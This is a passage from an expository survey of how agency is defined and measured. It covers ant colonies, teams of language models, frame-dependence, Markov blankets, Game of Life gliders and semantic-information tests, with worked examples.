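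Tomczyk also concedes that a group meets the conditions only because of its living members. She says the same of a person and a device that continuously affect each other, such as someone solving a problem with a smartphone. In her view, the whole system is an agent, and it doesn't matter that only the human part sets the system's boundaries and goals. But this does matter if "agent" is meant to describe how the whole is organised. The person would maintain herself in much the same way without the phone, so she is mostly an agent using a tool. An insulin pump and its user, however, maintain each other, because she recharges and refills the pump and it helps to keep her alive.

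The table gives the verdicts on the two groups.

| Concept | Ant colony | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Functional: states that represent and motivate, and a capacity to act on them | yes, if the states can be spread over many ants | yes, if its records and plans guide what it does |
| Functional: consistent choice | yes, in the nest experiments | only with a suitable way of deciding |
| Organisational: closure | probably, through workers, larvae and nest | possibly, through posts and procedures |
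| Organisational: a standard of its own | survival of the colony, if lasting counts as success | disputed, since its purpose may be to finish a job and close |

### Several language models together

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) points out that companies and AI systems can both be non-human agents that pursue goals and affect society, so they raise similar questions, including who is responsible for what they do. A team of language models raises these questions about each model and about the team as a whole.

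Dai thinks a highly capable language model could meet List and Pettit's conditions by itself. Its weights and internal activity would represent the world, its fine-tuning and the user's prompt would motivate it, and it would act by producing text. But several models that each qualify as agents may still be no more of a group than the people sheltering from the rain.

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested whether a team of language-model agents is more than a collection of individuals. Ten copies of a model each propose a whole number, and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't see one another's guesses and don't know how many of them there are. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. Suppose the target is 205. If all ten guess 20, their total of 200 is too low, and if all ten then guess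 21, their total of 210 is too high. Agents that all make the same guess can never reach 205, because their total is always a multiple of ten, so some have to change their guesses while others keep theirs.

Riedl looked for synergy, which is information that several things provide only together. Suppose a lamp is on when exactly one of two switches is up, and people set the switches at random. Knowing one switch's position doesn't help you guess whether the lamp is on, but if you know both positions you can be certain, so all of the information is synergistic. By contrast, two thermometers that always show the same temperature provide redundant information about the room.

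One of his measures compares the group with its members:

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

Here V is the group's error in a given round, Xₖ is agent k's guess (relative to an equal share of the target), and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. S is positive if the group's current error gives more information about its next error than the total found by measuring the information from each agent's guess separately and adding it up.

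Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. The agents received basic instructions in the first, a character to play in the second, and both a character and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do in the third. Average S was above zero in all three. The agents differed more consistently from one another when they had characters, and more still when they also had to think about the others. The guesses of three agents together predicted the group's next error only in the third condition. Riedl concluded that prompts can turn a collection of agents into an integrated, goal-directed unit.

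The evidence for this is mixed. Only about 3.5% of the individual groups had a statistically significant S, no more than chance would produce, although the combined result for all the groups was highly significant. Groups in the last condition didn't succeed significantly more often than the others. In that condition, three agents predicted the group's error no better than the most informative two of them, so the agents seem to have coordinated only by aligning with the shared feedback. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but groups with more of both did better. Riedl got broadly similar results with three other capable models, but he used only one task.

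Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose that any system's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter to the task. Their evidence about teams of language models comes from the same guessing game, so it doesn't independently confirm the result.

Synergy may help to distinguish an integrated group from a mere collection, but it doesn't identify agents. The lamp and its switches have the maximum synergy possible for two switches and one lamp, and nobody would call them an agent. Synergy also depends only on the record of what the parts did, so ten lookup tables that made the same guesses as Riedl's models would have the same score. Riedl's groups also don't maintain themselves. A program written by the experimenters collects the guesses, adds them up and returns the feedback.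 If one of the ten models stopped responding, the other nine couldn't replace it and wouldn't detect its absence.

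## Whether agency depends on the observer's choices

Whether a payroll program affects its own later input depends on whether its saved files count as part of the program. A learning program with an actor and a critic contains two agents in a detailed graph and one in a coarser graph. Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that whether any system has agency can be judged only relative to a reference frame, which is a set of prior choices like these about what to count.

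### Four choices about a thermostat

Abel and colleagues define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal. They start from Barandiaran and colleagues' three conditions and split one of them, normativity, into two. An agent must then have a boundary, be the source of its actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that someone has to make a choice before applying any of these conditions, and their main example is a thermostat.

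- **Boundary.** The thermostat could be just the metal strip, or the strip, the dial and the wiring, or all of these and the heater. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the similar example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or as a separate object, depending on what she is doing with it.
- **Source of action.** When a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, one could say that the wall performs the action of falling. A causal model can show that the source lies elsewhere, but Kenton and colleagues say that their own method for finding agents gives answers relative to the variables in the model.
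- **Goal.** A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be said to have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. Since some goal fits any behaviour, an observer needs a further principle to exclude the silly ones, such as a preference for simple goals or Dennett's test of usefulness.
- **Adaptation.** A working thermostat changes its output when the room cools, but it always follows the same rule. It adapts if any change of output counts, and doesn't if only a change of rule counts.

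Abel and colleagues conclude that agency itself depends on the frame, because it consists of the last three conditions applied to whatever the boundary encloses. They expect this to hold however people refine the definition. They describe the argument as purely philosophical and leave a mathematical definition of reference frames and a formal proof to later work.

### From relative to arbitrary

Abel and colleagues also call the choices arbitrary, which is a stronger claim. If a passenger walks forward at one metre a second along a train moving at 30, her speed is one metre a second relative to the train and 31 relative to the track. Neither figure is her "real" speed, but once the frame is fixed, her speed is a matter of measurement, and a simple rule converts one figure into the other. Observers in both frames also agree on how quickly she is moving away from her seat. The frames that Abel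 and colleagues describe don't yet have such a rule, so we can't say in general which facts about agency would stay the same when the frame changes.

Some of the four choices seem less arbitrary than others. If a causal model of a remote-controlled car leaves out the person with the controls, the car may look like the source of its own movements. Adding that person to the model corrects a mistake. The choice about adaptation may be only a choice of words, because changing one's output and changing one's rule are different properties. A thermostat changes its output but not its rule, and people who use separate words for the two properties have nothing left to disagree about. The choice of a principle for excluding silly goals is harder to settle, since people can reasonably disagree about which goals are simple.

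Even if each condition for agency depends on where an observer draws the system's boundary, it doesn't follow that agency does. A weathervane responds to its surroundings by turning when the wind changes, but the wind moves it. If we count the vane and the moving air as one system, the movement comes from within, but the system isn't responding to anything outside. Moving the boundary changes which condition is met, but neither system meets both, so neither is an agent.

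Later formal work accepts that agency is relative to some of the observer's choices and tries to constrain them. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) requires a modeller to state what counts as outside the system, which large-scale states to treat as objects, how far ahead to look, and what policy maintains the system. Under those choices, a system is an agent if it can stay within safe states, its large-scale states hold together for long enough, and its actions make a difference outside it. The paper denies that this dependence on choices is "an arbitrary observer effect", because it compares systems only under matching choices, much as one compares the speeds of two trains by measuring both from the track.

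Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, go further and give a test that some choices fail. Several parts may be described as one agent only if the coarse description correctly predicts what happens when an experimenter intervenes on the detailed system. The program with an actor and a critic passes. The actor seeks high scores from the critic and the critic seeks accurate predictions, so neither directly pursues the reward, but they prove that describing the pair as one reward-seeking agent is accurate.

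They also prove that agency sometimes can't appear at a higher level of description. If all the parts of a supposed agent follow fixed rules, whatever else changes, and an accurate coarse description keeps all the differences between the inputs those parts receive, then the whole isn't an agent except in the trivial sense in which anything is. The condition about inputs is needed because a description that omits those differences can make a fixed device look adaptive. For example, a gate might always open for red cars and never for green ones. If the description records only "a car arrived", the gate will open more often when more of the cars are red, and its rule will seem to have changed.

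Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much pollution to allow. They changed some citizens' preferences and predicted the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent. When the countries used median voting, the average error was 0.14, compared with 1.25 for a baseline that ignored the changes. When one randomly chosen citizen dictated the result, the error was 5.08, worse than the baseline's 4.65. So an observer can call all of these countries agents, but doing so gives good predictions only when the countries combine their citizens' preferences in certain ways.

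### Where a learning program ends

A program that learns to play a video game often shrinks the screen image before its neural network processes it. Jiang (2019) points out in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* that one can treat the shrinking as part of the agent or part of its environment. This choice doesn't affect how the program runs, but it changes several quantities that researchers use to describe the program.

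Suppose the screen shows picture A or picture B, equally often, and the two look identical once shrunk. The agent earns a point for pressing left after A or right after B. If the shrinking belongs to the agent, the environment offers two distinct pictures, and the optimal policy earns a point every time. If the shrinking belongs to the environment, the agent always receives the same blurred picture, and the optimal policy earns half a point on average. A program that always presses left also averages half a point, so it is optimal under the second boundary but earns half the optimum under the first. Russell and Norvig judge an agent's rationality by what it has perceived, so their verdict on this program would depend on whether perception starts before or after the shrinking.

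Jiang lists the quantities that vary in this way, including the optimal policy, the value functions (the total reward to expect from each state) and the Bellman error (how inconsistent value estimates are from one step to the next). In the extreme case, one could move every random number the game will ever use into the environment's initial state. Nothing would then happen by chance, and the optimal agent would know every random outcome in advance.

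Other quantities, such as a fixed policy's expected reward from the usual starting conditions, don't depend on the boundary. For example, the program that always presses left earns half a point a round wherever the boundary is drawn. Jiang also reworks the analysis of a standard learning algorithm so that its assumptions and guarantees hold under any boundary. This is roughly what a theory of reference frames for agency should do, because it separates facts about the machine from facts about the description and shows that researchers can do much of their work with facts about the machine.

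The usual mathematics doesn't specify which side of the boundary is the agent and which is the environment. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) defines an agent as a function from past signals to the next action, and an environment as a function from past signals to the next observation. Swapping the labels "action" and "observation" turns each into the other. By this definition, a room could be an agent that senses whether the heating is on and acts on the thermostat by warming up. *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) says the standard model assumes from the outset that agent and environment are clearly separate. Barandiaran and colleagues' condition of interactional asymmetry was meant to provide a way to tell which is which.

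### Markov blankets

Some researchers hope to discover an agent's boundary with statistics. A set of variables B is a Markov blanket between the variables I and E if, once we know B, learning E tells us nothing more about I. In symbols,

p(I, E | B) = p(I | B) p(E | B)

Suppose a thermostat's switch responds only to its sensor reading. The heating is more likely to be on in cold weather, so knowing the weather helps us predict whether the switch is on. But if we already know the sensor reading, knowing the weather doesn't improve our prediction, so the reading is a Markov blanket between the weather and the switch.

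In his free energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston divides a system and its surroundings into internal, external, sensory and active variables. For a bacterium, these might be the chemistry inside the cell, the surrounding water, the receptors and the flagella. The sensory and active variables form the Markov blanket. In 2013 he argued that if the whole arrangement settles into a stable long-run pattern, the internal variables will appear to infer what is happening outside. If so, researchers would find the boundary between an agent and its environment in the dynamics instead of choosing it themselves.

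In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues object that this argument uses one term for two different things. Markov blankets began as a tool in statistical modelling, where they show which variables a modeller can ignore when predicting another. Bruineberg and colleagues call these "Pearl blankets", after the computer scientist Judea Pearl. "Friston blankets" are supposed to be real boundaries between agents and the world. Finding a Pearl blanket in a model doesn't show that the thing modelled has a Friston blanket. Showing that requires further philosophical premises, which the mathematics can't supply, however successful it is.

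If sunlight sometimes warms a thermostat's switch directly, the sensor reading isn't a Markov blanket in a model that includes sunlight, though it may still look like one in a model that leaves sunlight out. Blankets are also too common to identify agents by themselves. Even a stone has one, because once we know how its surface temperature has varied, knowing the weather doesn't help us work out the temperature in the middle.

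In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) identify a further problem. The literature contains two formal definitions of a Markov blanket. One requires internal and external variables to affect each other only through the blanket. The other requires the long-run probabilities to factorise as in the equation above. Biehl and colleagues prove that neither definition implies the other.

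Something can be a blanket in the sense of influence without being one in the statistical sense. Suppose a lamp between two rooms flashes red or green at random every minute, and a person in each room writes down the colour of the previous flash. The two people can't affect each other, so the lamp is a blanket in the sense of influence. But their notepads always show the same colour, and the lamp's present colour gives no information about which. Someone who knows the present colour can therefore still learn what is on one notepad by looking at the other, so the lamp isn't a blanket in the statistical sense.

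Biehl and colleagues also show that a system can satisfy both definitions without its internal variables having the relation to the outside world that Friston's interpretation requires. An extra assumption in some later papers would leave the sensory variables with no direct influence on the internal ones, although the word "sensory" suggests such an influence. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) describes the difficulty of obtaining a Markov blanket in two standard models of systems that are out of equilibrium, as all living organisms are.

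Biehl and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the general idea, and their criticisms don't affect models that assume an agent from the start. In *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) replied that some of the criticisms were correct but none undermined the principle. Even if they are right, someone still has to choose the variables and one of the two definitions before looking for a blanket.

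### A glider in a fully known world

In a bacterium, uncertainty about the boundary could simply reflect ignorance of the biology. The Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented, avoids this problem because its rules are completely known. It consists of a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. Every other cell is off at the next step.

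A glider is a pattern of five "on" cells that changes shape and, every four steps, reappears one square further along a diagonal. Each cell is part of the glider only briefly. Randall Beer has studied gliders for two decades as simple models of autopoiesis, or self-production. In *Bittorio revisited* (2019), he worked out every possible history of a glider in sufficiently small grids.

Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul, in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, describe the glider as a network of 352 processes with 5,912 links between them. Each process turns one cell on or off, or keeps it as it is, and its result usually helps to enable other processes at the next step. Thirty-two of the processes depend on others but enable none, so they lie outside the closed network. They involve "waste" that the glider sheds as it moves. The network gives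 a reason to exclude these cells from the glider, though an observer could easily have included them because they are next to it and result from its activity.

Beer and colleagues then derived the conditions under which a glider survives. They considered a region of 78 cells, large enough for the glider, the cells around it and the cells around those. The region has 2⁷⁸ possible patterns, or about 3 × 10²³. About 1.44 × 10¹⁷ of them have a glider in the middle, and the glider survives the next step in only about one in 790 of these. Nobody set these limits, whereas in most earlier models of viability a programmer had to specify what would count as death.

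Beer and colleagues still had to choose what counts as destroying a glider. They count it as destroyed if anything disrupts its organisation at all, but the limits would be different if they counted it as surviving whenever it re-formed immediately afterwards. They therefore describe their result as still partly dependent on the observer, even though they know everything about the glider's world.

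Using closure to draw the boundary is itself a choice, as Abel and colleagues could add. But once someone has made that choice, which processes maintain one another is a matter of fact, as with the constraints in an organism. A self-maintaining system therefore determines a boundary, or at least a narrow range of them, for anyone interested in self-maintenance.

This doesn't make the glider an agent. *Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life* (2020) reports Beer's finding that a block, a square of four cells that never changes or moves, also meets Maturana and Varela's conditions for autopoiesis. *Simulated Autopoiesis in Liquid Automata* (2024) objects that the boundary of such a pattern is only the surrounding cells that must be in a particular state, on or off, for it to survive. Unlike a cell's membrane, this boundary can't hold anything in or keep a disturbance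 out.

### Which part of a language-model system is the agent

The parts of a language-model system don't maintain one another, so we can't use closure to tell where the agent ends. At least four things could be the agent: the trained weights, one running instance of the model, the model with the program that calls it, or the character the model presents to users. *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014) raised the same problem for simpler programs, where it can be unclear which lines of code belong to the agent and which to the environment. It suggested drawing conceptual boundaries around parts that are relatively connected and stable, but recognised that the larger program may matter morally too.

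Suppose a thousand developers are using the same coding agent, each on a separate task. Halfway through, the company that runs it replaces the model with a newer one but keeps the transcripts and the surrounding programs. The table shows how the candidates differ.

| What counts as the agent | Agents at work | After the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | one | a different agent |
| A running instance | a thousand, or more if several servers share a task | different agents that inherit the old transcripts |
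| The model with its program and transcript | a thousand | the same agents with a new part |
| The character | one, or a thousand if each conversation has its own | the same character, if its manner and aims survive |

Whether the agent learns during a task also depends on the choice, because the transcript changes but the weights don't.

The choice of what to count as the agent also matters in practice. If a coding agent deletes a customer's files, the company could retrain the weights, which would affect every user, or stop one instance, which would leave the other instances running. It could remove the program's permission to delete files, which would work no matter which model the program called. Or it could rewrite the instructions that define the character, which might change how the agent talks about deleting files without making it less able to delete them.

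Software conventions may settle some of these questions before philosophers do. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) argues that the conventions of today's agent frameworks will determine where identity, authority and responsibility lie. If a framework represents an agent's authority only in the wording of a prompt and keeps no record of where the agent's memories came from, later software will inherit those decisions. An investigator might then be unable to find out which part of the system had permission to delete a file.

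In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle contest an assumption behind the whole list of candidates, that agency is purely a property of an individual. They trace this idea through decades of AI research. If they are right, even a perfect way of picking out the individual would leave something out, such as the people and institutions around it.

Some candidates for the agent are better than others for explaining how a coding agent's parts work together on a task. Editing the transcript to say that a test failed can change the system's next action, and so can replacing the model or altering the program that carries out its commands, but editing the transcript of another developer's task has no effect on that action. This is a reason to group the model, program and transcript for one task together, rather than to group all thousand tasks. By Jørgensen and colleagues' standard, there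 is no reason to treat the thousand as one collective agent unless doing so predicts how they respond to interventions. However, they all use the same weights, so a flaw in the weights could make all of them delete files in the same circumstances. Someone who wants to predict that kind of failure has reason to study the weights, even if she doesn't consider them an agent.

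## Tests that examine organisation instead of behaviour

After deciding where a system ends, an investigator can try to measure how it is organised. Closure of constraints is hard to measure directly, because a living cell has thousands of constraints and the effect of one on the upkeep of another is rarely visible. Several researchers have therefore proposed quantities to estimate from data, usually after interfering with the system.

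### Information that a system needs

A tree's rings carry information about past rainfall, but the tree doesn't need it. Standard information theory measures such correlations whether or not they are useful. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, call them syntactic information and define semantic information as the part that a system needs to go on existing. To find it, they scramble the correlations between the system and its environment and measure how much less viable the system becomes.

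Suppose that food lies to the left or right of a cell with equal chance, and the cell has time to try only one side. Its internal state always matches the side with the food, so it holds one bit of information about the food and always survives. To scramble this bit, an experimenter keeps the same mix of internal states and food positions but pairs them at random. Half the cells then go the wrong way and starve. If viability is the probability of survival, the value of the information is

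ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled) = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5

Suppose the cell also holds 1,000 bits about its environment that make no difference to its survival. Scrambling all 1,001 bits has the same effect as before, so it doesn't show how many mattered. Kolchinsky and Wolpert therefore also consider partial scrambling, which removes the system's ability to distinguish some states of its environment but not others. The amount of semantic information, one bit in this example, is the least information that can remain without changing the system's viability.

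They also simulated an agent in the middle of a row of five locations, one of which contains food. It starts out knowing exactly where the food is, which takes log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. But it can eat food from a neighbouring location, so it only needs to know whether the food is at the far left, at the far right or within reach. These have probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, so the semantic information is

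−(0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.6 log₂ 0.6) ≈ 1.37 bits

An investigator who uses the probability of survival must know which of a system's states count as alive. Kolchinsky and Wolpert avoid this requirement by defining viability as negative entropy, because a living thing's atoms can be arranged in far fewer ways than a dead one's. Suppose the cell has 2¹⁰ equally likely living states and 2³⁰ equally likely dead ones. If it always survives, its entropy is 10 bits. If it survives half the time, its entropy is 1 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 30 = 21 bits, so one bit of information about food raises viability by 11 bits. A disadvantage is that low entropy doesn't show that a system has remained the same kind of thing, since a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy.

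### Rocks, hurricanes and a tray of ice

Kolchinsky and Wolpert illustrate the test with three thought experiments. Rocks are no more likely to crumble within a year if someone swaps them between fields. A hurricane needs a constant flow of energy, but if someone moved it to another stretch of warm ocean under cold air, it would be about as strong an hour later. Birds that have hidden food for the winter, however, can't find their stores if someone moves them to an unfamiliar forest, so more of them die.

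A candle flame would presumably score as low as a hurricane, since it would burn equally well on another candle. This reason for excluding flames is simpler than the one from closure of constraints, which relies on the difference between direct and indirect dependence.

But the test can also give a high score to something that isn't an agent. Suppose a cook always puts trays of ice in freezers and trays of stones in ovens. The contents of a tray then carry one bit about the temperature around it. Scrambling this bit puts half the ice in ovens, where it melts. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's second measure avoids this result by counting only the information that a system acquires over time. They define this as how much the present state of the environment helps to predict the system's next state when the system's present state is already known. Anyone who knows that a tray contains ice already knows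 that it is in a freezer, so the tray acquires no information. A bacterium climbing a gradient keeps acquiring information about its surroundings.

If someone scrambles the signals from a thermostat's sensor, it heats the room at the wrong times but lasts just as long, so it has no semantic information about the temperature. A robot vacuum cleaner that loses track of its dock ends up with a flat battery, which lowers its viability if "existing" means running, but not if it means being intact. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the scientist chooses the viability function. She also chooses the boundary, the starting conditions and the timescale. Over an hour instead of a year, losing their food stores would hardly affect even the birds' survival.

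They suggest making these choices less subjective by searching for the boundaries and timescales that give the highest scores. The more semantic information a system had, the more it would count as an autonomous agent. They leave open which of their measures to use, and the measures can give conflicting results. If a mutant bacterium senses food and swims away from it, the information shortens its life and so has negative value. The amount of semantic information is still positive, because scrambling it would change the bacterium's viability. The mutant would therefore be less of an agent than a rock if judged by the value of its information, but more of one if judged by the amount.

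By design, the framework does not address what internal models a system has, if any. A planning robot and a copy that looks up its moves in a table would get the same score if their survival depended on the same movements. So the test shows that a system's persistence depends on information, but not which of its parts use the information or whether the system maintains those parts.

### A forager with a faulty sensor

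Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, applied the method to a simulated forager. The only previous application they knew of was a short study of synthetic cells. Their forager moves in a straight line at constant speed and burns fuel. When it detects food, it turns towards the food and collects it once close enough. The forager dies when its fuel runs out, and they measure its viability by its expected lifetime.

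Sowinski and colleagues scrambled the forager's information by adding noise to its sensor. At noise level η, the forager turns in a random direction within 180η degrees of the food. Each detection provides log₂(1/η) bits, which is three bits when η is 1/8 and none when η is 1. They ran the simulation 10,000 times at each of 200 noise levels.

The forager lived about as long with a noisy sensor as with a perfect one until the noise reached a critical level, called the semantic threshold. Beyond that level, its expected lifetime fell sharply. Some noise is harmless because the forager only has to pass close enough to food to collect it. If it detects food from five times the distance at which it can collect it, its heading can be wrong by up to 11.5 degrees, so it needs only about four bits per detection. Other ways of moving and other definitions of viability gave similar results.

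Sowinski and colleagues chose a range of forager speeds at which food was scarce but could still be found. A faster forager would find so much food that it would be practically immortal, and a broken sensor would presumably do it little harm. A system that can use information to survive may therefore score low because survival was easy in the test conditions.

They say that viability in this theory comes from the system itself, unlike a goal that someone assigns to it. That overstates the case for their own model, in which the programmers decided that an empty fuel tank meant death.

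### Finding something to test

All of these measurements require someone to separate the system from its environment first. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, proposes a way to pick out entities in a simulated world. His idea is that each part of an entity makes the other parts more probable, much as finding a cell's membrane makes it more likely that its enzymes are nearby. For one way of dividing a pattern into parts, the measure is

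log₂ [p(whole pattern) / (p(part 1) × p(part 2) × …)]

Suppose two lamps are always both on or both off, equally often. The pattern "both on" has probability 0.5, and the product of the lamps' individual probabilities of being on is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the measure is log₂(0.5/0.25) = 1 bit. It would be zero if the lamps were independent. Biehl takes the lowest value over all possible ways of dividing a pattern into parts, so one part unrelated to the rest disqualifies the pattern. Because patterns can extend through time, an investigator doesn't have to match up separate snapshots when, for example, two gliders collide in the Game of Life.

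The number of possible divisions grows so quickly that the measure is impractical for large systems without approximations. Biehl's worked examples have only two variables. He points out that soap bubbles also have this kind of unity. He defines action and perception for such entities, but not what it would mean for them to pursue goals.

### Memory and changing rules

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that if we infer agency only from behaviour, behaviour in effect becomes the definition of agency. They propose sorting systems into three classes by how they turn inputs into outputs:

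- In Class I, the output depends only on the present input, apart from noise and adjustments from outside.
- In Class II, the output also depends on an internal state that earlier inputs have affected, but the rule for combining them is fixed.
- In Class III, the system's own activity changes the rule.

If I is the input, R the output, ε random noise and T the rule, a Class III system follows

Rₜ = Tₜ[Iₜ] + εₜ, Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ)

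where G determines how the rule changes. Kagan and colleagues propose that only Class III systems can be agents.

They simulated one system of each class. The Class I system was a switch that they call a thermostat. The Class II system was an ideal memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on past voltages. For Class III, they added a mechanism that slowly adjusts the memristor's sensitivity in response to its recent activity. They fed all three systems rising and falling signals and tracked how strongly and quickly each responded.

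| System | Output plotted against input | Strength of response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Thermostat" | two straight lines | constant | none |
| Ideal memristor | a loop that it keeps retracing | settles to a constant | small and fixed |
| Self-adjusting memristor | a loop that drifts | rises as the signal speeds up | grows |

A loop is a sign of memory, because the same input produces different outputs depending on what came before. A drifting loop suggests that the rule itself is changing. Kagan and colleagues don't try to measure adaptivity precisely, so their test assigns a system to a class instead of giving it a score.

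The self-adjusting memristor shows why the condition is not sufficient. It belongs to Class III, but few people would call it an agent, since it is an electrical component whose designers wrote its target values into its equations. Whether the condition is necessary depends on the concept of agent. A pigeon with consistent, unchanging preferences would be a rational agent in the economists' sense even if it never changed its rule.

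The simulated "thermostat" switches on and off on a fixed schedule, regardless of its input, so it is closer to a heating timer. A thermostat that turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 may have it on or off at 20, depending on which limit the room last reached. The graph of such a thermostat would therefore contain a loop, putting it in Class II. Kagan and colleagues list on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although "bang-bang" is an engineering term for on/off control.

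The line between Classes II and III is also unclear. The self-adjusting memristor follows equations that never change. If its sensitivity counts as part of its internal state, it has a fixed rule and a longer memory, and belongs in Class II. A coding agent is ambiguous in the same way, because its transcript could count as part of its state or as part of its rule. Kagan and colleagues reject the view that agency depends on a frame of reference, but their classes seem to need one. Their measurements also use only inputs and outputs, so they could not distinguish the self-adjusting memristor from a lookup table large enough to produce the same drifting loop.

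### Acting before the change arrives

In *A Matter of Time*, Amahury López-Díaz and Carlos Gershenson distinguish four conditions that other writers often run together.

| Condition | What the system does | What doesn't qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | regenerates the constraints it depends on | a flame |
| Goal-directedness | responds to disturbances in ways that keep it viable | a machine that only pursues its designer's target |
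| Agency | uses a structure that it maintains itself to adjust its dealings with its surroundings in light of what may happen | a thermostat |
| Open-endedness | develops new things to sense, new ways to act or new standards of success | a program that only tunes fixed parameters |

López-Díaz and Gershenson argue that anticipation is the mark of agency, starting from the fact that constraints wear out. An enzyme, for example, works for a limited time, so the cell has to replace it before too many copies fail. What the cell does now must therefore suit what it will need later. They consider this a primitive form of anticipation, and think agency begins when anticipation also guides the system's exchanges with its environment. A bird that hides seeds in autumn prepares for a shortage that hasn't begun, whereas a thermostat responds only once the room has cooled.

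They propose a six-step procedure to test whether a system maintains its own constraints:

1. State what needs explaining, and choose a provisional boundary and timescale.
2. Separate lasting constraints from the faster processes they channel.
3. Draw a graph of what maintains what, including anything supplied from outside.
4. Disturb each supposed constraint, with controls for general damage.
5. See whether the system repairs or replaces it.
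6. Repeat the analysis with other reasonable boundaries and timescales.

For example, in the simple cell with a membrane, an enzyme and a transporter, the fourth step would show whether the membrane depends on the enzyme or on ready-made molecules from the broth.

López-Díaz and Gershenson then suggest six measurable signatures, which they call provisional. Three of them bear on agency:

- semantic closure, the share of the structures linking signals to their effects that the system maintains itself;
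- measurement–control complementarity, how well present sensing predicts later action and present action predicts later sensing;
- anticipatory modulation, how far internal variables predict and affect the system's future viability.

The others concern new possibilities for action, continuing novelty, and how efficiently a system learns while staying viable.

The formula for semantic closure weights each structure by its importance to viability. Suppose three structures have weights of 5, 3 and 2. All three do their jobs, but an experimenter has to keep replacing the third, so the score is (5 + 3)/10 = 0.8. A factory-made vacuum cleaner scores zero, even if its sensors work well.

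To test for anticipatory modulation, an investigator first measures how much the system's internal variables improve her predictions of its future viability, compared with predictions from present conditions alone. She then disrupts those variables and measures how much worse the system becomes at keeping itself viable. López-Díaz and Gershenson require both results because an internal variable might predict future viability without affecting it, or affect it only through ordinary feedback.

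They also give a simpler formula, which predicts the system's actions and includes its history among the things the investigator already knows. This could change the result for a bacterium. Chemical modifications to the receptors of *E. coli* record recent concentrations. If the investigator already knows those concentrations in detail, learning about the modifications will hardly improve her predictions, so the bacterium will score close to zero. The modifications could be very informative, however, if she knows only the present concentration.

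A thermostat might pass both parts of the anticipation test. When the room is at 20 degrees, knowing whether the heating is on helps to predict the temperature a minute later, and jamming the switch eventually takes the room out of the thermostat's range. If staying in that range counts as viability, the thermostat fails only the other requirements, because it doesn't maintain its own parts and the range isn't its own standard. So the account still relies heavily on closure to exclude systems like this, even though anticipation is supposed to be the mark of agency.

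López-Díaz and Gershenson present their verdicts on particular systems as hypotheses. They expect a cell to be autonomous. They think a language model by itself is not, because it doesn't maintain its hardware, energy supply or standards of success, though it could be part of a larger system that does. For social groups, they leave most entries as question marks. They also suggest how to study *Physarum*, a single-celled slime mould. If disrupting its internal calcium rhythms impaired its adaptive behaviour while the chemical gradients around it stayed the same, this would be evidence that the rhythms guide its actions.

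Some results could count against a supposed agent. For example, if disturbing its anticipatory structure had no specific effect on its adaptive behaviour, the claim about anticipation would fail. It is harder to say what would refute the theory. López-Díaz and Gershenson write that if self-reproducing chemical vesicles scored as strong agents, the measures would be too permissive. This is a sensible way to calibrate the measures, but it means a high score would lead them to revise the measures before reconsidering whether vesicles are agents.

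They accept that an investigator must choose what to observe, what to disturb, and which boundaries and timescales to use, and they recommend fixing many of these choices before the experiment. They also advise against combining the signatures into one score, so a system can be rated strong in some respects and weak in others. They don't yet have the mathematics for a system that acquires entirely new variables, as open-endedness requires.

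### From simulations to a real bacterium

The table shows how little these tests have covered so far.

| Test | What the investigator does | Are there degrees? | Which of the seven cases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic information | scrambles information and measures the loss of viability | yes | none measured, though a bacterium serves as an illustration |
| Biehl's measure of integration | compares the probability of a pattern with those of its parts | yes | none |
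| Information-processing classes | varies the input and records the output | three classes | a simulated "thermostat" |
| López-Díaz and Gershenson's signatures | disturbs parts, watches for repair and compares predictions | yes, on several scales | none measured, only hypotheses about similar systems |

The bacterium is probably the easiest of the seven to test next. To see whether its survival depends on information about food, a biologist could put normal *E. coli* in a gradient of scarce food alongside mutants that swim but can't follow the gradient, and compare how long they survive. She should find little difference in a well-stirred broth, where the food is the same everywhere. She could also stop normal cells from making a receptor, wait until they had lost it, and then remove the block. If they rebuilt it, that would show that the cells maintain their own means of getting information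 about food.
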